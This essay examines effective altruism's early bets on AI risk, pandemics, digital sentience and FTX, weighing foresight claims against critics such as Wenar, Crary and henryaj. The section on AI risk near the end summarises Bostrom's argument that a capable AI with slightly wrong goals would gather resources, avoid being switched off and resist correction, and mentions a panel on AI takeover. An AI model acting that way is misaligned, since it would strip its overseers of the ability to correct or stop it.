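# Effective altruists' early bets on AI risk and pandemics: how good is the record, and what does it predict?

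## What effective altruists bet on, and how a bet can be judged

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It took shape in the United States and Oxford between about 2007 and 2011, and at first focused mainly on charities that fight poverty and disease. Some of its members then put money and careers into subjects that most institutions ignored or thought far-fetched: the danger that advanced AI might escape human control, pandemics far worse than governments were planning for, and the possibility that AI systems might have experiences that matter morally. The movement also embraced Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 and whom a jury later convicted of fraud. Both admirers and critics use this history as evidence of how well effective altruists judge what other people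 overlook.

### Origins and organisations

Effective altruism grew partly out of charity evaluation. By GiveWell's own account, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left their jobs in 2007, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and started GiveWell as a full-time project. GiveWell looks for charities that achieve the most per dollar.

The other root is philosophical. At Oxford, Toby Ord argued that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by many orders of magnitude, so a donor who does not compare them can easily lose 99% of the good the money could have done. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. According to MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), the name "effective altruism" dates from 3 December 2011, when seventeen people who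 were setting up an umbrella organisation voted for it. That organisation became the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement but does not direct it. A sister organisation, 80,000 Hours, gives career advice.

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and GiveWell (2017) dates its independence to June 2017. Coefficient Giving says it has made over $5 billion in grants since 2014, including more than $1 billion in 2025. AI was not an obvious cause for it. Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy in its early years, wrote in a 2016 post, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, that he had changed his mind about the risks of advanced AI and about the effective altruism community.

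Much of the movement's interest in catastrophe came from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study large questions about the human future and which ran until April 2024. Ord belonged to both the institute and the movement. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an insider's history that is by its own account neither unbiased nor complete, describes "substantial cross-pollination" between the two: effective altruists took up the institute's ideas about existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential), and the institute began to choose research topics by asking where its work would make the greatest difference.

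The institute was also involved in Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in November 2006 and led to the forum LessWrong. LessWrong's users discuss how to reason well, and many of them worried about AI long before that was popular. In the early years, the forum was one of the most common places where people first heard about effective altruism. By the *EA Survey 2022*, that route had become less common, and personal contact was the most common at 22.6%.

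### Whose successes and failures count

Effective altruism has no membership list and no leader. MacAskill's definition does not help much in deciding who counts as an effective altruist, because he designed it to be broad. It describes two projects, working out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources and then acting on the answer, without naming a cause or requiring any sacrifice. Almost anyone can sign up to that and later deny having done so.

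This looseness is a serious problem for a track record, though harmless for most purposes, because a small change in what counts can add a major success or remove a disgrace.

The institute held its first conference on AI in January 2011, almost a year before effective altruism had its name. Sandberg attributes 60% of the institute's funding from 2005 to 2016 to the Oxford Martin School, 20% to the reinsurer Amlin and 20% to private donors. Open Philanthropy's two big grants, £1.6 million and £13.3 million, arrived in 2017 and 2018. Defining the movement by its money therefore excludes much of the early thinking about AI, while defining it by people and friendships can include nearly all of it.

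The same thing happens with failures. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA, describes Bankman-Fried as once the face of the movement. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) also counts Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda Research, the trading firm tied to FTX, as an effective altruist. Fraud by members should stay in the record, even though it violates the movement's own code, which lists "integrity" among the guiding principles that the Centre for Effective Altruism attached to its definition. If dishonesty ended membership retroactively, no fraud could ever appear in the record, and the record would be worthless as evidence of whom effective altruists trust.

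AI companies are harder to place. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that many adherents have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) criticises the movement for these ties. The AFP report describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a key figure in the movement's early days, but he now keeps his distance from it. His reasons may be sincere, but the label has also become a political liability, because Trump administration officials spent September 2026 attacking effective altruism by name. From within the movement, Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, argues that a loud minority preoccupied with AI catastrophe has come to represent a movement that is mostly different. She would give bednets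 and housing reform the central place instead.

The fairest rule treats credit and blame alike. It counts a bet as the community's own if people who openly identified with effective altruism at the time, or organisations they ran or mainly funded, staked something on it. By this rule, Bankman-Fried counts, whatever anyone said about him afterwards, and so does Open Philanthropy's funding of AI safety. The Future of Humanity Institute before 2011 counts as an ally, so effective altruists get credit for adopting its ideas but not for discovering them. Anthropic is a borderline case. Its early ties to the movement still matter when an executive disowns them, but it is also a large company with outside investors and does not simply serve the movement's aims. Anyone who credits effective altruism with Anthropic's safety research must also accept that the movement shares responsibility for the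 company's part in the race to build more powerful systems.

### The vocabulary of bets and forecasts

A *contrarian bet* is money, careers or reputation committed to a view that most relevant experts or institutions did not share at the time. Katharine McCormick made one when she funded research that the medical establishment largely shunned and that led to the contraceptive pill. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* presents her as a model, and the funder has deliberately looked for such bets for a decade. In the essay's 2016 version, the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, accepted that it would sometimes go against conventional wisdom and some expert opinion, and suspected that much of the best philanthropy fails.

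The reasoning rests on expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's size multiplied by its probability. The funder's essay illustrates this with two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 deaths, while the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500, the grants have the same expected value, even though the second will usually achieve nothing. The funder also says in the essay that it suspects its estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic.

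A *neglected problem* is one that receives few resources relative to its importance. For example, Coefficient Giving (2025) attributes around a million deaths a year to lead poisoning, about as many as malaria or tuberculosis, yet philanthropy was spending only $10–15 million a year on it before a joint fund began in 2024. A neglected problem need not involve a contrarian bet. Hardly any doctor doubts that lead is poisonous, but donors had given it little attention.

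The *AGI transition* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) is the period in which AI matches and then exceeds people at most intellectual work, and society changes as a result. It would include, for example, a decade in which machines took over most accounting, programming and scientific research, and governments had to rebuild their tax systems in response. MacAskill now wants the movement to make this transition a central mission.

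A forecaster can use the *inside view*, which means reasoning from the particular causes at work in a case, or the *outside view*, which means looking at how similar cases have usually turned out. A family takes the inside view when it lists every step of fitting a new kitchen and estimates six weeks. Their neighbour takes the outside view if she expects ten weeks because most kitchens in the street took that long. A *base rate* is how often something happens in a comparable set of cases. If eight of the last ten kitchens were late, the base rate of lateness is 80%.

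It is easy to say what counts as similar for kitchens, but not for AI. Advanced AI could be grouped with new technologies that frightened people, a category with many false alarms and a low base rate of disaster, or with encounters between a more capable group and a less capable one, which have a much grimmer history. Much of the disagreement over effective altruists' judgement is about which comparison deserves more weight, and how far a detailed argument about causes should override either.

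*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days she gave a 70% chance of rain. Coefficient Giving asks its grant investigators to forecast the odds that a grant will succeed and then tracks the results. This is the right habit, but such a record is mostly informative about questions that resolve within a few years.

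### The four commitments

These bets differ in age and in kind. Sandberg's history gives the dates for the Future of Humanity Institute, and Coefficient Giving says its support for AI safety began in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT's release.

| Commitment | Date | What effective altruists or their close allies staked |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 2011 at FHI; 2015 at Open Philanthropy | Careers, then large grants, on the view that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe |
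| Pandemics | By 2017 | Research and policy work on severe outbreaks, including engineered pandemics (from pathogens that people deliberately design or modify) |
| Digital sentience | Early 2020s | An FHI research programme on whether AI systems could have experiences that are good or bad for them |
| FTX and crypto | Until November 2022 | The movement's reputation, and plans that relied on Bankman-Fried's fortune |

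The last row, FTX, is a different kind of bet. Betting on AI, pandemics and digital sentience meant judging that the world was paying too little attention to these problems, whereas relying on FTX for money meant judging a man and his business. Someone could be very good at the first kind of judgment and very bad at the second.

### Four tests

Each commitment faces the same four questions. Was it early? Was it contrarian? Was it correct? Did acting on it help?

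Being early means acting before most institutions did, and it must be shown by dated evidence, such as a paper, a grant or a hire. Memories are poor evidence because people who turned out to be right remember their warnings better than their doubts. Anyone who worries about everything can easily be early, so false alarms must be counted too.

Whether a bet was contrarian depends on what the relevant experts thought at the time, which is hard to tell if they said nothing. They may have never considered the question, rather than rejected it. In that case, an outsider who raised it first may deserve credit for curiosity, but not for better judgement than the experts.

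A prediction can be judged correct only if it is precise enough to be wrong. "AI will become very capable" and "AI will probably destroy humanity" are different predictions, and the second can be wrong even if the first is right. Predictions stated as probabilities are harder to judge. If a forecaster gives a disaster a 10% chance and it does not happen, that does not prove her wrong. Only a long series of such forecasts can show whether events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

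Whether a bet helped depends on its *counterfactual impact*, the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. This can be negative, or zero if others were about to do the same thing.

An invented case shows how the answers can differ. In 1998 a small foundation estimates that an old dam has a 30% chance of failing within twenty years. The state's engineers consider the dam sound, and no other donor is interested. The foundation attributes the risk to poor concrete, campaigns for repairs, and in 2003 pays for a thicker wall. This reassures the operator, who raises the water level. In 2009 the hillside beside the dam gives way, which the foundation had never considered, and the higher water makes the flood larger.

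The foundation was eleven years early and clearly contrarian. Its record on correctness is mixed, because the dam failed for a reason its argument did not cover, and one failure cannot show whether 30% was the right number. On the last test, counterfactual impact, it did harm, though it meant well and had seen a danger that the professionals denied. Suppose instead that the operator had left the water where it was, and that the state had already scheduled the same repairs for 2004. The foundation would have been just as early and just as contrarian, but its counterfactual impact would have been to get a wall built one year sooner.

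## What defenders and critics say the record shows

People who agree on most of the facts about effective altruists' early bets draw very different lessons from them. Some see a community with unusual foresight. Others think that its admirers picked out the successes afterwards and that the ideas came from elsewhere. Some think that effective altruists saw a real danger and then helped to create it. Others think that effective altruists are good at judging ideas but bad at judging people, and cite Bankman-Fried as the main example. A person can hold several of these views at once.

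### Foresight

MacAskill made the case for foresight in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He had once argued against the idea that the present is an especially important time in history. He took the outside view, reasoning that very few moments can be pivotal and that technology had advanced at a fairly steady rate for a century. The inside view of AI predicted a sharp break with the past. Since 2017 he has been comparing how the two views perform, and he thinks the inside view, as certain people in and around effective altruism use it, has "consistently had the right answer".

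MacAskill gives four examples: COVID-19, when a vaccine would arrive, the growth of solar power, and the progress of AI as developers trained larger models with more computing power. The COVID-19 example shows how the reasoning works. If a disease has 1,000 cases and the number doubles every five days, there are 64,000 cases after a month. In January and February 2020, anyone who took such growth seriously could see that ordinary life was about to change, although nothing similar had happened in living memory. MacAskill adds that some of these people bet their own money on their predictions and earned far more than the market did.

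He also admits that the test was informal and wishes he had made it more formal. Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, do not share many of his current views. Their dissent on AI counts for less than it once did, because they underestimated the last eighteen months of progress by more than AI experts did (Todd, 2026, *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

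The informality matters because nobody wrote down in 2017 which predictions would count, or whose, so a failed inside-view forecast could easily have been forgotten. In three of the four examples, something was growing fast and kept growing. The examples are good evidence that it is a mistake to ignore a steep trend because its consequences would be strange, but much weaker evidence about questions with no trend to extend, such as whether an advanced AI would turn against people. Solar power could even support the outside view, since extending a price curve that has held for decades is arguably a form of it.

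Besides the comparison, MacAskill points to the evidence about AI itself, which he thinks is far better than it was in 2017, because models now do well on tests of machine-learning research and researchers have measured how quickly computing power and algorithmic efficiency are growing. He also draws a lesson from having misjudged early work on AI. In 2012 and 2013 he attended the seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about machines more capable than people, and found them frustrating and "pie-in-the-sky". He now considers that work enormously influential, and hopes that early research on other neglected problems of the AGI transition can have a similar effect. The story helps his case less than he suggests, because although the early work proved valuable, MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, attended the seminars and did not expect it to.

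Dylan Matthews, an outsider who changed his mind, makes the same case more bluntly in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026). He takes back an article he wrote for Vox in 2015, after his first visit to Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference. He had expected to hear about bednets and caged hens, but most conversations were about AI. He feared that speculation about a technology that did not exist would distract the movement from the world's poorest people and from animals. He now thinks it is extremely obvious that he was wrong.

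He says he went wrong partly because he trusted mainstream institutions to notice anything so important. If AI were going to transform society, he reasoned, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. Neither was happening. He now thinks these institutions are worse at prediction than he had assumed, or have little incentive to try. He was also biased against anything that seemed futuristic. He could think about self-driving cars, because companies were already testing them, but an AI that could outsmart a person required too many leaps of imagination.

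Matthews concedes less than his title suggests. He credits the people he met in 2015 with being open to the possibility that AI would improve quickly and change society a great deal, but he does not say they were right about how dangerous it is. He points out that they disagreed with each other then and still do. He now trusts the community much more, both because of that openness and because some of its members have since made accurate short-range forecasts, but he calls this a blunt heuristic. He is still extremely sceptical of predictions that the economy will grow 30% a year, though in 2015 he would have dismissed them outright.

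In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, one reader goes much further and would extend the same trust to researchers who think the welfare of AI systems deserves serious attention. That is a big step, because nobody has found a way to check whether a model has experiences, while the importance of AI is now plain to everyone.

Matthews says he now works for Coefficient Giving, so he is not a neutral judge. A larger problem is that he does not remember everyone he met at the conference. He recalls talking to Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who is now responsible for the personality of its model Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety organisation Redwood Research. A visitor would forget the people who staked their careers on AI and achieved little.

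### Selection and borrowed credit

A community that proposes forty strange ideas, each with one chance in ten of being right, should expect about four to be right. If its admirers list only those four, the community will look prophetic. Matthews himself mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, as a case where similar speculation went badly wrong.

In *The sad decline of effective altruism*, a former organiser of a university group thinks effective altruists crave weird and contrarian ideas almost like addicts. The examples include forum posts on whether time machines threaten human survival and whether to warn aliens by radio that humanity may soon build a dangerous AI. These examples are slightly unfair, because people risk nothing by writing a forum post.

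The former organiser's complaint about longtermism is more serious. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a top priority because far more people may live then than now. MacAskill founded the Forethought Foundation in 2018 to work on it. The former organiser says the foundation spent millions of dollars and closed in 2024 without finding a single promising new project. An admirer might reply that the research was worth doing anyway, or that its results will take longer to appear. But an honest list of the movement's bets has to include this one, which looks much less impressive than the bet on AI.

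Other critics focus more on who thought of the successful bets than on how many bets failed. According to *The sad decline of effective altruism*, longtermism is mostly a new name for older work. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote about the enormous value of the human future in 1984, Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002, and NASA has been looking for dangerous asteroids since at least the 1990s.

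In *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) objects that the usual story of effective altruism's origins leaves out the circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That story begins with Peter Singer's 1972 argument that people in rich countries have strong duties to the poor. The blogs of Yudkowsky's circle taught people to reason better so that they could create and control intelligent machines. Yudkowsky used the words "effective altruism" in a 2007 post, four years before the movement took that name.

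A sceptic in the forum's discussion of Matthews's essay argues that popular culture was already full of dangerous machines, citing *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. The sceptic thinks the Pope and the United Nations might have issued the same warnings about AI once language models became impressive, even without a safety movement.

The films are weak evidence because a director loses nothing if machines never rebel, whereas someone who gives up a career to work on the problem loses a lot. It also matters little whether a funder thought of an idea first. Coefficient Giving's job is to notice ideas that deserve money and that other donors have missed, and it can do that well with other people's ideas.

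Crary's history is harder to answer. If people who already worried about AI helped to form the movement, effective altruists may have inherited the worry instead of reaching it by comparing causes. Their success would be evidence for the judgement of Yudkowsky's circle, but would show little about effective altruism's own method for choosing problems. The best reply is that some of the movement's most important figures, including Karnofsky and MacAskill, started as doubters and changed their minds about AI. Still, both had spent years among friends who were worried about it, so their changes of mind are not fully independent confirmation.

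### Correct but harmful

Some of the harshest criticism comes from people who think the warnings about AI were right. The blogger henryaj, who has been part of the movement since about 2013, agrees in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that Matthews was wrong in 2015. But henryaj says that effective altruists who feared advanced AI ended up in important jobs at the companies building it, and that their work made it arrive sooner.

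Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early effective altruists, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. They intended it as a safety technique, but it also turned programs that only continued a text into useful assistants that companies could sell. A small group of effective altruists also worked out early that language models improve predictably as developers make them larger, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one. Amodei pushed OpenAI to scale up faster than many of its researchers thought wise, then left to found Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable models in the world.

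henryaj compares these people with Leo Szilard, the physicist who realised that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb. Szilard at first withheld his findings and urged his colleagues to keep quiet too. He pressed the American government to build the weapon only when he believed that Germany was building one. Effective altruists, in this telling, went straight to the second stage, at a time when it was not obvious that anyone else wanted to spend millions on training language models.

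People who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend, have made the same accusation against their own field. The field planned to make alignment advance faster than AI capabilities. *What just happened?*, a retrospective on that plan, describes how the field instead helped the three leading companies push towards AGI "under the banner of safety".

By November 2026, critics and defenders were arguing in public. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who says many researchers he knows regard Anthropic as "the most likely company to get everyone killed". More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September over safety. Anthropic told Nolan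 that it wants to create a "race to the top on safety", in which a careful company's commercial success forces its rivals to compete on safety too.

The protests show how far Anthropic has lost the trust of people who share its founders' fears, but not whether AI would be less advanced, or safer, if the company had never existed. henryaj admits that all of this might have happened anyway. A participant in the forum's discussion of Matthews's essay thinks the strongest criticism of early safety work is that it started the race sooner and intensified it, but admits not having looked into the history.

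Defenders in the same discussion credit the movement with better-staffed government institutes for AI safety, independent groups that test models, and programmes that train new researchers. Another participant replies that these are all intermediate steps, and that the sceptics were asking whether the steps reduce the danger and whether they would have happened without effective altruists. Neither side has an agreed way to measure its claim.

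If advanced AI poses no serious danger, then bringing it forward by a few years was not the terrible mistake that henryaj describes. Critics who hold the popular view that AI risk is a fantasy therefore cannot also blame effective altruists for bringing a catastrophe closer.

### Good with ideas, poor with people and institutions

FTX is the obvious example of misplaced trust, because people who depend on a friend's donations are badly placed to investigate him. Yascha Mounk, in *The problem with effective altruism*, points out that many of the movement's intellectual leaders were close friends of Bankman-Fried and that most of its core institutions had come to rely on his money. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), Crary adds that MacAskill had known Bankman-Fried since 2012, when he advised the then student to earn a lot of money so that he could give it away.

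In *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, the philosopher Leif Wenar (2024) calls Bankman-Fried the movement's "perfect prophet", rather than someone who strayed from sound principles. He thinks the only real difference between Bankman-Fried and the movement's founders is that Bankman-Fried has had to answer for what he did. Wenar traces the failure to the advice to earn as much as possible and give it away. He argues that someone who tries to squeeze profit out of every moment will never pay for "boring grown-up things like auditors and a chief financial officer".

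If Wenar is right that the movement's ideas led to the bad management, then the movement was not good with ideas either. But even on the movement's own terms, those ideas don't support managing a company badly. A donor who hopes to give away money for thirty years has a good reason to hire auditors, because bankruptcy would end the giving. Bankman-Fried may have reasoned as Wenar describes, but the advice to earn money and give it away did not require that reasoning.

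*The sad decline of effective altruism*, an essay by a former organiser, gives examples besides FTX. The organiser recalls a 2016 call in which a representative of a network that supported student groups advised organisers to make their fellow students' self-worth depend on their commitment to the movement. The essay also describes how the movement's main umbrella organisation bought an abbey for $20 million as a conference venue and put it up for sale two years later for $8 million. It alleges that people from Leverage Research, a Californian group that the former organiser calls a cult, held the top posts at the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2018 and 2019. This is one disillusioned member's bitter account, though the former organiser believes GiveWell's standards are as high as ever.

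Jacobin reports that, more recently, the fundraising body Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, who was convicted for her part in the FTX fraud, to its administrative staff. Many effective altruists objected. One could see the hire as mercy towards someone who has been punished, or as a sign that the movement still does not take fraud seriously enough.

The movement's largest donor may have had a similar problem with AI companies. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, relays a New York Times report on Dustin Moskovitz, who gave money to OpenAI and then fell out with its leaders as it became more of a business. He later helped start Anthropic, because it was supposed to put safety first, and attended its board meetings without a vote. He now worries publicly that Anthropic, and AI in general, is moving too fast for society to control. If effective altruists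 often misjudge the people they back, those mistakes would be especially harmful during the AGI transition, when a lot may depend on which companies deserve trust.

Professional investors trusted Bankman-Fried too, and they had more experience checking accounts. Effective altruists look unusually careless only if they missed signs that other people in their position would have noticed. MacAskill had known him for a decade by the time FTX failed, which might have given him better information than an investor had, or a stronger wish not to find anything wrong.

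### The press criticism of November and December 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and many of its employees became very rich on paper. On the same day Netflix released *The Altruists*, a drama about Bankman-Fried and Ellison. Hostile articles about effective altruism followed within days. Most of their arguments concern the movement's wealth or values and don't depend on whether its forecasts came true.

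In *Effective Altruism's big payday*, the philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026) argues that utilitarians, who judge actions by their total effect on well-being, can easily convince themselves that whatever benefits them is for the general good. For example, a rich effective altruist could defend private jets as a way to attract other rich people to the cause. This is a fair warning about self-deception, and it may help explain why the movement's leaders were so comfortable with Bankman-Fried's money. But it has no bearing on whether AI was worth worrying about in 2015.

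Alex Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, also objects mainly to the movement's values. He finds it unbecoming to put numbers on human lives, as Amodei did in 2010 when he guessed that an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. Shultz also notes that Amodei's involvement with effective altruism goes back to 2008, and that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Karnofsky. These ties strengthen the case for counting Anthropic as part of the movement's record.

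Shultz also complains that effective altruists believe they know better than everyone else what will happen. One could test this claim about the record against their forecasts. His leading example, Bankman-Fried, is the wrong test because we can learn little about anyone's skill at prediction from a fraud.

Jacob Davis, in Jacobin, addresses more directly how the movement chooses problems. Using a public database of grants, he calculates that Coefficient Giving gave away roughly $840 million in 2025, with nearly $490 million going to long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. The funder reports a total of more than $1 billion for that year, so the database may be incomplete. A reader who replied to *The sad decline of effective altruism* cites the same database as evidence that most of the movement's funding still goes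 to global health and animal welfare. Both could be right, since Davis counts only one funder in one year.

Davis argues that AI safety fails two of the tests that Coefficient Giving sets for itself. According to Davis, the problem is not tractable, meaning that extra work is unlikely to solve it, because nobody has a robust technical plan for making AI safe. Davis also says it is not neglected, because investors valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion. The tractability objection deserves an answer, but on neglect Davis confuses money for building AI with money for making it safe. If AI safety is well funded today, that is a good reason for a donor to look elsewhere in 2027, but it does not change how neglected the field was in 2015.

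Davis's main charge is that the money mostly sustains an insular subculture of researchers, conferences and fellowships. This is partly an objection to who benefits. Davis could have pressed harder on how it affects the record, because people who all depend on the same funder have a reason not to tell that funder it is wrong.

In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (2026), Elizabeth Scharpf, who trained as an economist in international development, accuses effective altruists of taking credit for other people's work. She points out that Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee pioneered the use of randomised trials to test anti-poverty programmes years before effective altruism existed, and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2019. She is right that effective altruists did not invent cost-effective charity, but her argument is about malaria nets and deworming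 and does not address the bets on AI, pandemics and digital sentience. The "moral laundering" in her title refers to a separate complaint, that promising to give away billions does not excuse making them recklessly.

Williams also objects to the movement's values, saying it is too open to handing the future to AI. A person could accept every forecast effective altruists have made about AI and still be appalled by the future some of them want.

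Defenders change the subject in much the same way. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, Peter Singer (2026) replied to attacks by the Trump administration by citing an October 2026 cover of The Economist that called effective altruism "this century's biggest idea". He also cited the movement's popularity among people who know its ideas, and the $1.4 billion that GiveWell and similar evaluators have helped to direct to charities, which should save more than 340,000 lives. Those donations are a very good reason to admire the movement, but they are hardly any evidence that its members can spot the next neglected danger.

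### The facts in dispute

Better evidence could settle much of this disagreement. The case that effective altruists showed foresight depends on how many serious bets they made, including failures that got little notice, and on what exactly they predicted. Matthews credits them with seeing that AI might change everything. Many of them also thought it might kill everyone, which the last decade's progress in AI does not confirm.

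Dated grants, posts and changes of mind could show how much of the credit belongs to others. The movement's way of choosing problems deserves some of the credit if most people who took up AI began as doubters and changed their minds after comparing it with other causes, but much less if most were already worried about AI when they joined.

Whether the warnings did harm depends on when AI companies would have trained very large language models without effective altruists, and whether anyone else would have paid for safety research in the meantime. henryaj's accusation is minor if the models would have come only a few months later, but very serious if they would have come several years later, unless the safety research that accompanied the faster progress was worth more than the lost time.

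How FTX reflects on the movement's leaders depends on what they could have known before November 2022, and whether people with the same information and less to gain were more careful. It also matters whether the people who chose AI and pandemics as priorities also vouched for Bankman-Fried. If they were different people, a donor could take the first group's advice on which problems to fund and have someone else check the accounts.

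## AI risk: how early the attention was, whose idea it was, and what has come true

Effective altruists worried about AI earlier than governments, banks and most universities, but much later than the people who first thought of the danger. In a 1951 lecture the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon surpass people, and said people should then expect the machines to take control. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), warned that a machine might act too fast for anyone to interfere, so its makers had to be sure they had given it the purpose they really wanted. Researchers now call this the alignment problem.

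In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, added the idea of runaway improvement. He argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought these fears to a wide readership in 2000, when he argued in *Wired* that people should give up some research in robotics, genetics and nanotechnology.

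Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an organisation around the subject in the same year, though at first he wanted advanced AI to arrive sooner. His Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned to the dangers only in 2005, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Nick Bostrom discussed these ideas with its members on mailing lists for more than a decade and drew on them for *Superintelligence* (2014).

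Bostrom argues that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a brilliant machine could have a worthless aim. He also argues that almost any aim gives a machine reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. He concludes that a machine with slightly wrong goals would resist correction, and would probably succeed if it were much more capable than people.

### How the movement's leaders came round

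Karnofsky first heard about the danger in 2007 and took about eight years to accept it. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, the long version of his 2016 post, he recalls that he found the subject fascinating and could follow the basic logic, but hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's views. He assumed there must be strong arguments against an idea that so many people found silly, even if he did not know them. It also did not reassure him that the institute's staff seemed to think they might build AGI themselves, well ahead of everyone else.

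Karnofsky thought that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion (GiveWell, 2010). He still did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. The following year he debated this with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. According to the transcript (GiveWell, 2011), Yudkowsky's admirers included an AGI developer at Google, so the institute had some technical support, but too little to convince Karnofsky.

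In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long and mostly hostile review, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He first set out the institute's argument as he understood it. Within 20 to 100 years, somebody might create a machine far more intelligent than people. It would probably have a utility function, a formula that ranks possible outcomes, and would act to bring about the highest-ranked one. People value only a tiny share of all possible outcomes, so a formula written without great care would lead the machine to wipe out humanity. Researchers therefore needed a theory of "Friendly" goals before anyone built the machine.

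Karnofsky thought that nobody should trust such a theory. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute switched the machine on, even after a hundred brilliant and experienced people had checked the theory. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

He also doubted that anyone needed to build a machine of this kind. Google Maps compares routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. He called such software a tool, as opposed to an agent, which does the same calculation and then acts on the answer. Almost all existing software could work as a tool, so he expected advanced AI to work that way too, and thought it would be much safer than an agent.

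He also criticised how the institute was run, and suggested that donors would probably help its mission more by withholding money for now. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing.

Karnofsky changed his mind mainly because he found out why the experts were silent. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning and learned that their colleagues mostly had no concrete argument against the danger. They were uninterested, or afraid of looking unserious. Karnofsky also skimmed Bostrom's book before it came out, thought its message was very similar to the institute's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, agreed that there was a problem, and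 Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing. Reports from a conference on the subject in early 2015 removed most of his remaining doubt.

He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, because the problem mixed technical and social questions and had no bearing on anything researchers needed to solve soon. This helps explain how outsiders could do better than professionals. An outsider needs much less skill to be right about a question when experts have not studied it.

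MacAskill once thought the seminars for Bostrom's book were fanciful. He now says in his interview with 80,000 Hours that most people do not realise where the ideas in today's debate come from.

By the summer of 2015 AI dominated Effective Altruism Global. Matthews remembers a headline panel on AI takeover with Bostrom, Russell, Elon Musk and Nate Soares of MIRI. Amanda Askell and Buck Shlegeris, two of the people he now credits with foresight, took up AI safety full time only later. In 2015 Askell was working on a philosophy PhD and Shlegeris was a software engineer at PayPal. The blogger Peter (2016) describes in *The AI Safety Landscape* how quickly the subject became respectable. In 2014 Yudkowsky could complain, with some justification, that almost nobody outside MIRI worked on it. At the 2016 conference, one of MIRI's talks sounded much like a talk by someone from mainstream AI.

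Karnofsky made AI a priority for Open Philanthropy that year and explained why in two essays. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. By one of his more concrete tests, AI would probably qualify if it could do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at about the same cost as people. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and Open Philanthropy later specified that this meant by 2036.

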